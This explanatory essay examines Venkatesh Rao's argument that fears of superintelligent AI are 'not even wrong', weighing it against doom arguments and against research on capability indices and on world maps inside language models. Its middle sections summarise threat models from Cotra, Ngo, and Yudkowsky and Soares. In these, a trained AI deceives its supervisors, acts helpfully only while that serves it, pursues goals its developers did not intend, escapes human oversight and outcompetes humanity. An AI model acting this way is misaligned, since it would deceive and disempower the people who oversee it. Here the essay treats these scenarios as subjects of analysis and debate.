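# Venkatesh Rao's "Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism" and its argument against AI doom

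## Rao, the 2022 essay and the fears it answers

Venkatesh Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* is a philosophical essay from August 2022 about the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will turn on humanity or destroy it. Rao argues that this fear is meaningless rather than false, because people who fear a superintelligent machine have not yet described anything definite enough to be mistaken about. Rao calls the habit behind this fear hyperanthropomorphism, which means crediting AI with "super" versions of traits, such as intelligence and consciousness, that people see in themselves and define badly.

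Rao has written online since 2007, first on the now-retired blog Ribbonfarm and since 2015 in a newsletter, renamed Contraptions in October 2024. The essay belongs to the newsletter's series "Mediocre Computing", about the convergence of AI and cryptocurrency technology. Rao (2022), in *State of the Studio 2022*, called it "probably the most contrarian uphill battle I'm fighting". His position does not come from distaste for AI, which he has used since September 2026 at every stage of producing the newsletter, including writing the prose.

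The essay came out between August 6, 2022, the date of Rao's *August 2022 Core Dump*, two issues earlier, and August 21, when a post of the same title linked to it on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI catastrophe write. Its subtitle is "why fears of AI are not even wrong, and how to make them real". Physicists use "not even wrong" to insult a claim too muddled to test. As the second half of the subtitle suggests, Rao also tries to work out what an AI would have to be like for the fears to make sense. Rao had a habit of declaring this position and then walking away from the conversation. The essay's stated purpose was to put at least an outline of the argument on record, while reading the other side as generously as Rao could. Rao even grants, for the sake of argument, that computation alone could support experience, a view Rao does not hold.

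### The case that Rao opposes

Two terms recur in the standard argument for AI doom. *Superintelligence* means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. The argument then goes like this:

1. Superintelligence is possible, and somebody may well build it.
2. Its goals may differ from ours, because training gives developers only indirect control over what a system ends up pursuing.
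3. If its goals do differ, it could outcompete people for control of the world.
4. People who had lost that contest would get no second try.
5. So developers must solve alignment before they build a superintelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the book's companion website, they describe a new kind of entity, indifferent to people and "more likely to kill us as a side effect or stepping stone" on the way to its own ends. They reject other versions of the story. In one, an AI resents its unpaid labour and takes revenge, but nothing guarantees that a machine would have humanlike emotions. In another, an AI keeps working at its task like a runaway lawn mower, never knowing that its operators wanted something else. A system good enough at predicting the world would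 know what they wanted, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it would not care.

They deliberately claim little when they speak of an AI's "ends". Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had no passion for chess and no wish to prove anything, yet it behaved as though it wanted to win. When they write that a future AI may want things, they mean that it may similarly overcome obstacles and keep pursuing an outcome, whether or not it feels any desire.

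In the 2022 LessWrong discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave a version of the third step, about outcompeting people, that doesn't require a godlike mind. He expects engineers eventually to build AIs that run essentially the same algorithms as the adult brain of the mathematician John von Neumann, but 100 times faster. Such AIs could copy themselves instantly, and there could be billions of them with different skills. They would exceed a very gifted human only in speed and number, but Byrnes doubts that crushing humanity would take radically superhuman abilities.

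A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* described the danger without referring to minds. The commenter imagined a brute-force search through designs for industrial robots, using 10^100000 computing operations. The search simulates what each design would do to the world and picks the one whose effects come closest to a target. The winning design would be extremely good at hitting that target, which would include persuading people to build it. In this account, intelligence matters only because nobody has that much computing power. The commenter treats intelligence as a kind of compression, measured by how few bits of evidence a searcher needs to finish the search. The thought experiment shows that one can state the danger without mentioning consciousness or a point of view, but it can't show that any buildable machine is dangerous, because it assumes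 computing power that no one will ever have.

Rao explains the fear differently. In this account, worried people start from something measurable, such as how many moves ahead a Go program looks. They extend the trend, relabel the result as greater intelligence, and assume that sentience and the rest have grown alongside it. Finally, they treat the imagined bundle as a being with a character and intentions, which then needs "aligning". Rao suspects that sincere believers do this unconsciously, and allows that their positions vary a good deal. The essay's stated target is informal talk, which Rao estimates makes up about 90% of popular discourse about AI. That restriction is reasonable, but it means the argument may not apply to Byrnes, or to Yudkowsky and Soares, even if it works against the informal talk.

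### Ordinary risks and special fears

Rao does fear some of what AI might do. Killer robots and drones could kill more efficiently than guns and missiles. A program might misread X-rays, a bad software update might disable a whole fleet of Teslas and cause pile-ups, and trading algorithms might lose billions. He also includes the harms of social media algorithms. He considers all of these ordinary engineering risks, like bridge collapses, chemical pollution and nuclear war. He calls them "hard problems but not categorically novel" and thinks the usual methods of engineering risk management can address them.

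That list includes nuclear weapons, which Rao says outright can end the world, so size cannot be what separates an ordinary risk from a special one. Rao can therefore consistently accept that AI might kill a great many people while rejecting the idea that it calls for a new kind of safety work.

Rao calls a fear of AI "special" if it applies to no other technology and arises from crediting the machine with magnified human traits. He puts such fears on a level with fear of ghosts or of going to hell, and compares them to the dragons drawn on old sea charts. A captain who trusted the chart might load magic weapons and spell books, while the actual dangers of the voyage were storms and sharks. A spear meant for a dragon might still work on a shark, but only by luck, and the spell on it would add nothing. Rao sees alignment research as roughly like this preparation for dragons. He doesn't object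 to alignment in the plain engineering sense, in which a steering wheel aligns a car's wheels with the driver's intention and a thermostat set to 68°F solves an alignment problem.

Rao's distinction is easy to apply to drones and X-rays, but harder to apply to the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which understands its operators' wishes and pursues something else. Fear of that machine counts as special, and so as nonsense, only if "pursues something else" attributes to it a human trait that it cannot have. Yudkowsky and Soares say it does not, and cite a chess computer as evidence. Rao's distinction cannot settle this by itself, because the disputed case belongs under "ghosts" only if the rest of his argument succeeds.

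### Time in place of intelligence

In *Superhistory, Not Superintelligence* (2021), Rao had already suggested measuring powerful AI in time. He started from a lesson in a 2009 Google paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*: simple algorithms with more data beat complex algorithms with less. If so, Rao reasoned, a modern system's intelligence lies mainly in the experience it has absorbed rather than in its code.

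In training, very powerful computers compress an enormous record, such as games, text or miles of driving, into a compact model. The finished model takes little computing power to use, and often a phone can run it. A person can therefore borrow the results of more experience than anyone could live through. Rao calls this borrowed experience "Artificial Time", which people attach to their own minds like a prosthesis. "Superhistory" is his term for the accelerated past in which the machines accumulate it, at decades or centuries per week.

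Thousands of self-driving cars can pool everything their sensors record, but a teacher can pass on only conclusions, not the raw experience behind them. Every human tradition is therefore limited by what each person can learn and pass on to the next.

Rao's main example is the Norwegian chess player Magnus Carlsen, who took the world title from Viswanathan Anand in 2013. Carlsen was 21 years younger, and an old saying in chess held that experience beats youth, for a while. But Carlsen had grown up with strong chess programs on home computers and had learned far more from them than a human teacher could pass on. Commentators described his style as machine-like and said he pressed on in positions that players traditionally conceded. Chess players call a human and a computer playing as a team a "centaur". Carlsen had no computer at the board, so Rao called him a *latent* centaur and suggested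 he was perhaps "really 200 years old". By the same reasoning, Rao put the age of whoever unseated Carlsen at 2,000. Rao, then 46, expected a good AI writing assistant to make its user write like a 1,046-year-old.

Rao admits that these numbers are made up for rhetorical effect and that it is unclear what a "data age" of 200 would mean, though someone might find a systematic way to estimate one. The picture is still attractive because it explains real superhuman performance while the person remains the one who acts. Rao claims this advantage in the 2022 essay, writing that thinking of AI as time leads to no unusual fears, but grants that this model may also be philosophical nonsense, of a different kind.

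But it settles less than it seems to as an alternative to superintelligence. Several of Rao's examples don't involve a person working with the AI. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, surpassed human players by playing against itself, without using records of human games, and Rao expected AIs to make more and more decisions in domains where people have no experience. Calling a machine's advantage "time" leaves open what the machine would do with that advantage, so one with 10,000 years of digested experience and no person working with it is not obviously less worrying than a superintelligence.

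### The argument in four premises

Rao never sets the argument out formally. Drawn together from the essay and from what Rao wrote to readers afterwards, it comes to this:

1. Special fears of AI rest on scaled-up *pseudo-traits*. This is Rao's label for sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence as popular debate uses the words, which Rao considers nonsense in a sense borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle.
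2. A pseudo-trait refers to something real only in an entity that has *SIILTBness*, Rao's abbreviation for there being "something it is like to be" that entity, a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel.
3. Models that learn from internet data lack SIILTBness. Only something like a situated, embodied AI might have it, meaning one with a particular place in the world and a body that it cares about.
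4. Even an AI that had SIILTBness would pose only ordinary engineering risks.

The fourth premise comes from Rao's replies to readers, not from the essay, whose last pages suggest the opposite. There Rao describes how one might try to build an AI with a real point of view and then magnify its abilities, and says this might eventually lead to an alignment problem coherent and distinct enough to deserve special attention. Rao dismisses the prospect as unlikely, putting the chance of getting that far at about that of discovering that ghosts are real.

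The essay by itself supports a narrower conclusion than its tone suggests. If the first three premises hold, special fears about GPT-3, the language model Rao had in mind in 2022, or about a larger model of the same kind make no sense. For a machine with a body and a point of view, the essay offers only Rao's estimate of the odds, without a calculation. A reader who thinks the odds are higher has no reason to stop worrying unless the fourth premise is true.

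## Pseudo-traits and the step from intelligence to superintelligence

Rao's first premise is that each of the five pseudo-traits, including intentionality (here, roughly, having goals), is a word that refers to something real, but so badly that claims using it are nonsense. Rao considers it a second mistake to put "super" in front of such a word and apply it to a machine.

Rao parodies reasoning about pseudo-traits with a scale of sentience. A rock scores 0, a person 1, and GPT-3 0.8. With more processors, GPT-3 might reach 1 and later 100. Such sentences are easy to write and follow, so it is hard to notice that they are nonsense.

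### What Rao takes from Ryle

Rao borrows the idea of philosophical nonsense from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle thought a sentence with ordinary words and correct grammar could still be absurd if one expression in it was of the wrong logical type to go with the others. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, called this a category mistake. His example is a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the University is. The University is the way those buildings are organised, but the visitor takes it for another building. Ryle thought philosophers since Descartes had made the same mistake about the mind, treating it as a second thing hidden inside the body.

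One of Rao's examples of nonsense, "water is triangular", fits this test. His main objection to the pseudo-traits, however, is that they are badly defined, and a vague word need not involve a category mistake. Ryle did not think everyday mental words were defective either. Teachers, magistrates and parents call people careful, stupid or witty, are usually right, and know how to correct themselves when they are wrong. Ryle thought the trouble starts when people theorise about the words. He compared them to villagers who can find their way around the parish but can't draw a map of it. Rao's sailors, by contrast, steer by a bad map, with dragons on it. An engineer who says that a chess program is "trying to trap the queen" may be more like the villagers.

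Ryle also disagrees with Rao about what "intelligent" refers to. He denied that it refers to anything hidden behind a performance. In his example, a clown's tumble is clever because the clown does it on purpose, after much rehearsal and at the right moment, and no secret inner event has to accompany it. Rao holds that "intelligence" refers to something real only in an entity with SIILTBness. He could still be right, because experience need not be the hidden second performance that Ryle attacked, but he can't cite Ryle in support of tying intelligence to an inner life.

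Rao accepts that the pseudo-trait words point to something real, unlike the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who on Rao's reading treats the phenomena themselves as a confusion. Rao compares the pseudo-traits to dark matter and dark energy, which are names for parts of equations that seem to work but that nobody fully understands. He also thinks some philosophers use the words well by giving them narrower senses, including Ned Block on consciousness and Michael Bratman on intention. He likens them to alchemists who managed to do real chemistry with poor terminology. This is a large concession, because if Bratman can make "intention" useful by narrowing it, an AI researcher may be able to do the same. Rao then has to look at how particular researchers use the word.

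### How Rao thinks the fear forms

Rao divides the path from a measured trend to an imagined being into eight steps:

1. Experience is what ties words like "intelligence" to something real.
2. Fearful people skip over experience and go straight to particular pseudo-traits.
3. They extrapolate those traits from something countable, such as moves ahead in a game or the size of a model.
4. They turn the number back into the trait, so that seeing twice as many moves ahead becomes being twice as intelligent.
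5. They assume that other pseudo-traits, such as sentience, are rising in parallel.
6. They quietly give the combined result a point of view and a name, such as "superintelligence" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).
7. They predict how this being would behave from its supposed super-traits.
8. They conclude that it is a unique kind of threat, which calls for special work on "alignment".

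The first item is Rao's own premise, not a step in the reasoning of people who fear AI. The fifth would be the worst reasoning, since a longer search is no evidence that the searcher has begun to feel anything. The third and fourth matter more, because serious forecasters do extrapolate from measurements. But Rao names nobody who reasons through the whole sequence, so the sequence remains his guess about how other people think.

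His main example for those two steps is the board game Go. If a person can think 2 moves ahead, it is easy to imagine a being that thinks 30 ahead and to call the difference superintelligence. People then cite AlphaGo Zero as proof that the idea makes sense. But Go is a closed world, where players never have to wonder whether the board matches an outside reality. Outside Go, counting moves can give silly results. Rao says a printed bus schedule arguably "thinks" 1,000 moves ahead before its moves repeat, so by this standard it is "smarter" than anyone who can't memorise it.

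A reader on LessWrong pointed out that if roadworks force a diversion next Monday, the bus schedule will be wrong and can't correct itself. Ryle drew much the same distinction in 1949. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs flawlessly, but we don't call either of them intelligent, because we expect intelligence to include a readiness to "detect and correct lapses". The bus schedule is a poor stand-in for a Go program, which has at least a narrow form of this readiness, since it searches again from the new position whenever its opponent does something unexpected.

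Rao's example is still a useful warning about units. "Moves ahead" measures an ability only in a system that chooses between alternatives, and then only an ability at Go. Within a game, though, more of something countable can produce an ability that seemed different in kind. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares recall Kasparov's first game against Deep Blue, in February 1996. The computer gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage that Kasparov had thought no computer could see. Deep Blue had only a crude way of judging a position, but it examined so many positions that long-term consequences influenced its choice anyway. This is evidence against the claim that more search can only give more of the same, but it is not evidence about politics or engineering, where no one gives the machine a complete list of legal moves. The bus schedule is therefore still an objection to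 inferring general intelligence from a count of moves, though not to testing a system's abilities directly.

### From thermostats to gods

Rao also accuses his opponents of a "motte-and-bailey" manoeuvre, in which a debater retreats to a modest claim when challenged and later returns to the bold one. The modest claim here is that a thermostat "intends" to hold a temperature. The same word is then applied to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that pursues paperclips at everyone's expense, and finally to an inscrutable god pursuing a goal with 9,321,189 dimensions. People carry the confidence they rightly had about the thermostat over to the god. Rao sees the same problem with "intelligence". A trivial chip beats us at arithmetic, but he says someone still has to show that "general" intelligence is a coherent extension of this, and that turning up a "generality" knob eventually takes a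 machine past a threshold where it could callously kill us.

Ryle's work supports part of this charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that most expressions shift in logical force between contexts, and that unnoticed shifts often cause philosophical confusion. But he also thought that the different uses stay closely related, unlike the two meanings of "bank". So even if "intention" shifts between a thermostat and a planning machine, it may still mean something when applied to the machine.

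Rao also concedes that a thermostat-like controller has a kind of intentionality simple enough to make sense, and he does not require it to have experiences. Goal-directedness without experience is therefore meaningful, at least in simple systems, and Rao needs to explain why it should stop being meaningful in complicated ones. Complexity alone can't be the reason, because a chess program is far more complicated than a thermostat, but we can still say exactly what its goal is and check whether its moves serve it.

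Rao also suspects that optimisation theory, the mathematics of choosing the best option by some measure, is a nonsensical frame. If he is right, that would cast doubt on talk of "utility functions" that score possible outcomes. But he leaves the argument for another day, and as stated it concerns descriptions of beings that have experience, so it doesn't apply to a machine that has none.

### Arguments that do without the traits

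Several readers objected that careful arguments about AI risk never relied on pseudo-traits. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who imagined a vast search through robot designs also gave a real example, evolution. It isn't sentient or intelligent, or an agent in any ordinary sense, but from time to time it produces a contagious virus that disrupts civilisation. Viruses evolve to make more copies of themselves, so one is unlikely to kill everybody. The commenter reckoned that if virus evolution lacked that restraint and ran 1,000 times faster, it would kill us all within months.

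That figure is a guess, and Rao could reply that epidemics are an ordinary risk, so the comparison classes AI as an ordinary risk too, which fits his argument. The comparison still shows that a search without a point of view can arrive at something disastrous. But it doesn't answer Rao's charge for every AI risk argument, and the commenter admitted that some versions rest on something like agency or intelligence.

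A longer reply on LessWrong cited two 2022 accounts of how ordinary training methods might produce a dangerous system. In the first, by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, developers train one powerful network on many tasks, including software development, novel-writing and forecasting. They reward it according to human feedback and other measures of performance. Training on such varied tasks favours a system that can make long plans and find solutions its trainers didn't foresee. As a side effect, the system also learns about its trainers' psychology and its own circumstances. It might then behave helpfully only for as long as that worked to its advantage.

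The second account, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, has three phases:

1. The network learns to represent outcomes that go with high reward across many tasks. These representations are what Ngo means by its "goals".
2. It learns enough about its situation to pursue goals its developers didn't intend while still earning high reward in training.
3. Its abilities outgrow human supervision, and it begins to plan over longer periods and on a larger scale.

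Ngo had some evidence for the first phase. Researchers had found neurons that corresponded to winning at chess or capturing an opponent's flag, and a system in a toy environment had attempted to deceive its human supervisor. In 2022, Ngo relied mostly on reasoning for the second and third phases.

Neither account derives a mind by scaling up a single number, and neither mentions sentience. Both use words that sound human, such as "deceive", and "situational awareness" sounds rather like Rao's "self-awareness". But researchers can define situational awareness narrowly, as the extent to which a model can use facts about its own training and surroundings, and then test for it. This is close to Ryle's view that the difference between a cunning act and an identical-looking accident lies in "testable explanatory-cum-predictive assertions". Cotra and Ngo may still be wrong about what training produces,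 but to show that, Rao would need evidence about training, which a charge of nonsense doesn't provide.

Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly criticise anthropomorphism, and say they reject it even when it favours their own conclusion. They mention old pulp magazine covers on which bug-eyed aliens carry off beautiful women. They guess that the artists imagined themselves as the alien without setting aside their own desires. They call the opposite error "mechanomorphism", the assumption that a machine must behave like a stereotype of a machine. Kasparov made this error in 1989, when he called the idea of a computer world chess champion ridiculous.

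Rao could agree with all of this about the magazine covers. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what is left without the human desires. They think a system that competently pursues an outcome is left, while Rao thinks nothing definite is left that warrants special fear.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor is closer to Rao. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor argues that "superhuman" means "human, but more so", and that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us. A machine that feels nothing is therefore not superhuman just because it does tasks well. Vallor put this objection to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023. Bengio's website defines superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", which doesn't depend on any of Rao's five words. Vallor finds this definition vague about what counts as a task,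 but shares Bengio's worry about unpredictable AI in critical infrastructure and defence. One can therefore reject the vocabulary of superintelligence and keep much of the concern.

### Is "general" ability one quantity?

Bengio's definition does not rely on consciousness, but it leaves open Rao's question of whether ability across many tasks behaves like a single quantity that can increase or decrease.

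The Epoch Capabilities Index treats it that way. The research group Epoch AI builds the index from 41 standard tests, or benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). Not every model has taken every test, so Epoch uses models that took several of them to estimate the tests' relative difficulty. The statistical technique, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. It gives each model a single capability score and each benchmark a single difficulty score. A model scores higher by doing better on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* likens the result to an IQ test and warns that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the same approach to forecast future capabilities.

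So there is now a definite procedure for scoring models on "general capability" that involves no claim about experience, which counts against the idea that the phrase must be nonsense. The procedure doesn't establish that there is a single underlying trait, because a method designed to give each model one number will do so whether or not such a trait exists. Newer models also tend to be better at most things, so one scale could fit the scores well even if many separate skills had improved over the same years.

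Separate indices for mathematics and software engineering rank AI models differently. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. These gaps are small on a scale that puts the older models Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single number is therefore a useful summary for comparing AI models, though it loses some detail.

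It works less well for comparing AI with people, as "superhuman" requires. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an attempt to add human test-takers, calls a single axis for both "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so they have no single level of difficulty. The paper proposes giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. High scores also don't guarantee competence at a job. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met its standard for an employee.

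In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for failures by 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and with four tries they could solve every family. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

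These results make it harder to picture a machine that is "more intelligent" than a person in every respect. Kelly and colleagues note that the same kind of model has contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But the exam overstates how often models fail at easy things, because the researchers used an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong. The best models could usually find the right answer, so much of what the exam measures is unreliability. People are also uneven and unreliable, and we still find it useful to call some more capable than others.

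Rao is right that nobody has found a threshold of generality beyond which a machine becomes dangerous, and the Epoch scale doesn't mark one. But the doom argument requires a machine to be good enough at particular things, such as planning, persuasion and engineering, rather than to cross such a threshold. A machine could be very good at those things and still miscount coffee mugs.

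## Experience, bodies and what a model can learn from text

Rao's second premise is that "intelligence" and the other pseudo-trait words refer to something real only in an entity that has experiences, so he would not call a machine intelligent merely because it was very good at planning, persuasion and engineering. His third premise is that models trained on internet data have no experiences.

### What it is like to be a bat

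Rao takes his idea of experience from Thomas Nagel. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel proposed that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. Bats find their way by listening for echoes of their own cries. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day, but would learn only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat, and doubted that we could learn this from facts about its nervous system.

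Rao thinks technology could give us part of the experience of being another creature. A helmet might turn sonar signals into pressure on the scalp, for example. Memory is a harder obstacle than the senses, because being you involves everything you have lived through. To fully experience being another creature, you would need your memories wiped and its memories transplanted. The receiving brain would also have to be at least as complex as the original, so a salamander could never get an idea of being a person, though a person might get a rough idea of being a salamander. Rao assumes that experience begins at about the salamander's level of complexity, and admits that this line is arbitrary.

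Rao defines SIILTBness as whatever the pseudo-trait words are collectively meant to refer to, and says it entails that the entity has a "coherent quality of experience". Talk of a "super" trait then makes sense only if the machine has SIILTBness and its experience is more richly entangled with reality than ours in at least one respect. Rao calls this richer entanglement hyperness.

### The Salamander of Theseus

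Rao uses a thought experiment to ask whether a computer could have SIILTBness. It borrows from the Ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about a ship whose owners replace its planks one at a time until none of the original wood is left. Here, engineers replace a living salamander's neurons one by one with silicon circuits that do the same job, until they have a robot salamander, A. They also build a similar robot, B, all at once. Philosophers use "zombie" for something that behaves as if it had experiences but has none. Rao lists four possible outcomes:

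1. The procedure slowly kills the salamander, and both robots are zombies.
2. A has experiences and B is a zombie.
3. B has experiences too, and the procedure lets the salamander find out what it is like to be B.
4. Experience emerges in A during the replacement, through its connection with the living animal, and B remains a zombie.

Rao finds none of these outcomes satisfactory or obviously true. He can't think of a reason why experience must appear or vanish along the way, or why it couldn't, so he leaves the possibility open. But he could have narrowed the list, because he has already granted, for the sake of argument, that computation can support experience. If A and B run the same computations, it is hard to see how only one could have experiences, which counts against the second and fourth outcomes.

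Rao's example is the salamander, which is not very intelligent, and he concludes that SIILTBness has little or nothing to do with how intelligent a creature is. Experience could still be required for intelligence even if the two do not increase together, but Rao then needs a reason to think so.

### Whether intelligence requires experience

Rao claims that the pseudo-trait words point to nothing in a machine that lacks SIILTBness, meaning there is nothing it is like to be that machine. His only reason is close to a definition, because the claim follows automatically if SIILTBness is whatever those words point to. This is harmless for "sentience" and "consciousness", which most people already use to talk about experience, but it is a problem for "general intelligence" and "intentionality". People who fear AI often use those two terms for abilities that one can test without asking whether the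 machine feels anything, and Rao himself allows a thermostat a simple kind of intentionality.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define intelligence without mentioning feelings. They call an agent intelligent if it has motivation, can make predictions, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. Motivation here means that the agent ranks some states of its surroundings above others, and learning from experience means that it changes in response to what has happened to it. They regard consciousness as a feature of human intelligence in particular, so an algorithm that cared about nothing could still qualify as intelligent. Like Rao, they have picked a definition that suits their conclusion, and they concede that other definitions might lead to a different one. Still, their definition gives "intelligent" a clear meaning for a machine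 with no inner life, contrary to Rao's premise that this can't be done.

Rao compares a superintelligent GPT to Douglas Adams's joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue. The joke works because colours don't do anything. But GPT-3 could write a passable paragraph, and someone could ask whether a later model wrote a better one.

The second premise would be more than a definition if machines without experience also proved incompetent. One reader of the essay asked why a computer could beat every human at chess but not at politics or war. Rao could answer that chess is a closed world, and that a model trained on internet text has no contact with the open world where politics and war happen. That answer relies on the third premise, which evidence can test.

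### Bodies and worlds

Rao thinks robots have two features that give experience a chance to develop. *Situatedness* means having a particular place in space and time and a boundary separating it from everything else. *Embodiment* means being made of matter that the entity cares about and may try to protect, grow or perpetuate. Rao's rough test for situatedness is whether a person could inhabit the robot's body through a virtual-reality headset connected to its sensors and motors. His rough test for embodiment is whether damage to the robot's body could register in that person's brain, perhaps as pain.

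These tests fit badly with Nagel's point, which Rao stresses. Someone who wears a headset connected to a drone learns what it is like for a person to look through the drone's camera, but the drone need not experience anything. At most, the tests identify machines whose sensors and boundaries resemble an animal's.

Rao's better argument relies on what he calls *worldlike* experience, which has enough structure for a mind to sort it into a self and an outside world. He starts with the psychologist William James, who described a baby's experience as a "blooming, buzzing confusion". As children grow, they come to take for granted that they have a boundary and that a world exists beyond it. They form maps of themselves and the world, and recognise other minds. Rao argues that they can do this because the world exists and has a regular structure. Things within reach are fully three-dimensional,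 while objects farther away shift predictably as we move. We know places beyond the horizon only indirectly, and the night sky looks flat.

Rao thinks internet data has nothing like this structure. He writes that it "isn't about anything, the way an infant's visual field is about the world". He calls it a junk heap of recorded sensations and of text by people the model has not yet learned to represent. He thinks a model trained on it could at best have a surreal, dreamlike experience. The order of the training data might give it some sense of time, but it would have no sense of space, distance, physics or a body. Rao allows that such a system might be dangerous in the way a psychotic stranger with a brick is, but he would not call that "super".

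Rao makes an exception for AlphaGo Zero. He says there may be something it is like to be that program, because it played a sequence of games against itself in a small, orderly world that it could usefully divide into something like self and other. But AlphaGo Zero has no body to protect, and its closed world lacks the distinction between map and territory that Rao says a growing child acquires. The exception suggests that orderly interaction is what matters to Rao, and that a robot body is only one way to get it.

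### Text and personhood

Six months later, after Microsoft had released a chatbot for its Bing search engine, Rao gave text much more credit. The chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, could seem manipulative, paranoid or stubborn, and some users felt real pity for it. In *Text is All You Need*, Rao (2023) concluded that digested text is enough for *personhood*, which he defined as the capacity to "see and be seen". People treat an entity with this capacity as a person without pretending, and they feel treated as persons in return. The volleyball that Tom Hanks's character befriends in *Cast Away* doesn't qualify, because at some level the character knows he is pretending.

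Rao compares what a chatbot does to acting. Agatha Christie distilled the people she had known into a written character, Hercule Poirot, and the actor David Suchet turned the text into someone viewers could believe in. A chatbot does something similar with text from millions of people. Rao adds that he has often met people he first knew online, and that they were usually much like their writing suggested.

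But personhood in this sense is about how others respond to an entity, and Rao denied that it amounts to full being. He thought text could support thinking but not doubt, because doubting means noticing that one's words may not match the world, and someone with only words has nothing to check them against. He found doubt missing from the chatbots' transcripts, and still argued that the fullest kind of AI would need a body.

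In 2022 Rao thought internet text was too incoherent for a self and a world to emerge from it. By 2023 he thought the same kind of text could produce a convincing thinking person. He can keep the third premise, since a machine can convince people without having experiences, but it now supports fewer conclusions about what text-trained machines can do.

A later note by Rao makes the remaining gap look easier to close. He distinguishes interior intelligence, used to process information, from boundary intelligence, used to decide what information to let in and when to act. Reading a book well takes the first, and choosing which book to read takes the second. He thought the AI of the time had only interior intelligence but could acquire boundary intelligence in "a very trivial way", by getting robot bodies and being let loose in real environments. In *Why mediocrity seems to be the key to innovation*,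 an interview with Sheffield, he said embodiment was already farther along than people realised, and gave a Waymo self-driving taxi as an example. He also advised anyone who thinks AI cannot do something to add the word "yet". If bodies are that easy to add, AI's lack of one offers little lasting reassurance, as Steven Byrnes had pointed out in 2022.

### Maps inside language models

Rao's claim that internet training gives a model no space or distance can be tested. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They fed the models tens of thousands of place names and recorded the internal activity each name produced. They then fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict latitude and longitude from that activity, and tested it on names they had held back. For the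 largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in location worldwide, though only 36% within New York City. Similar probes recovered the dates of historical figures, songs and news headlines.

A probe can find a pattern that the model doesn't use, or supply some of the geography from its own training. So Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out when they fitted the probe. It put those countries' cities in roughly the right direction but not the right place. Its errors more than doubled, though it still did much better than chance. They took this as weak evidence that the model had learned spatial features of its own. They described their maps as ingredients of a world model, not as a model of how the world changes or what causes what.

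Such maps can arise from very simple statistics. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed that how often two words appear near each other can depend on the distance in space or time between the things they name. They proved that a program that learns only from these counts will arrange the months in a circle and the years along a curve, and they found matching shapes in large language models. The shapes remained even when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words vary with the season.

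This is evidence against the claim that internet data isn't about anything, even though counting pairs of words is a long way from understanding geography. People who write about neighbouring towns tend to mention them together, so the text contains information about the distances between towns. Text is a record of the world, though a poor and indirect one compared with what a baby sees.

A model might contain a good map and still use it badly, as a dispute about models that navigate Manhattan shows. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on sequences of turns through Manhattan's streets. The best model made legal turns 99% of the time, but they concluded that it had no coherent map. The street map they reconstructed from its routes looked little like Manhattan, and its navigation got much worse when it was forced to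 take detours.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that model's internals and found an accurate map after all, with a distinct internal pattern for nearly every one of 4,516 intersections. They also changed the pattern for the taxi's current position to match an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test this way, the model responded in at least one case with the turn that leads from that neighboring intersection to the destination. The bad routes arose because the patterns overlap. On long journeys unlike those in training, the signal for the taxi's true position weakened and the pattern for another intersection could outweigh it, so the model chose a turn that didn't exist at the taxi's actual location.

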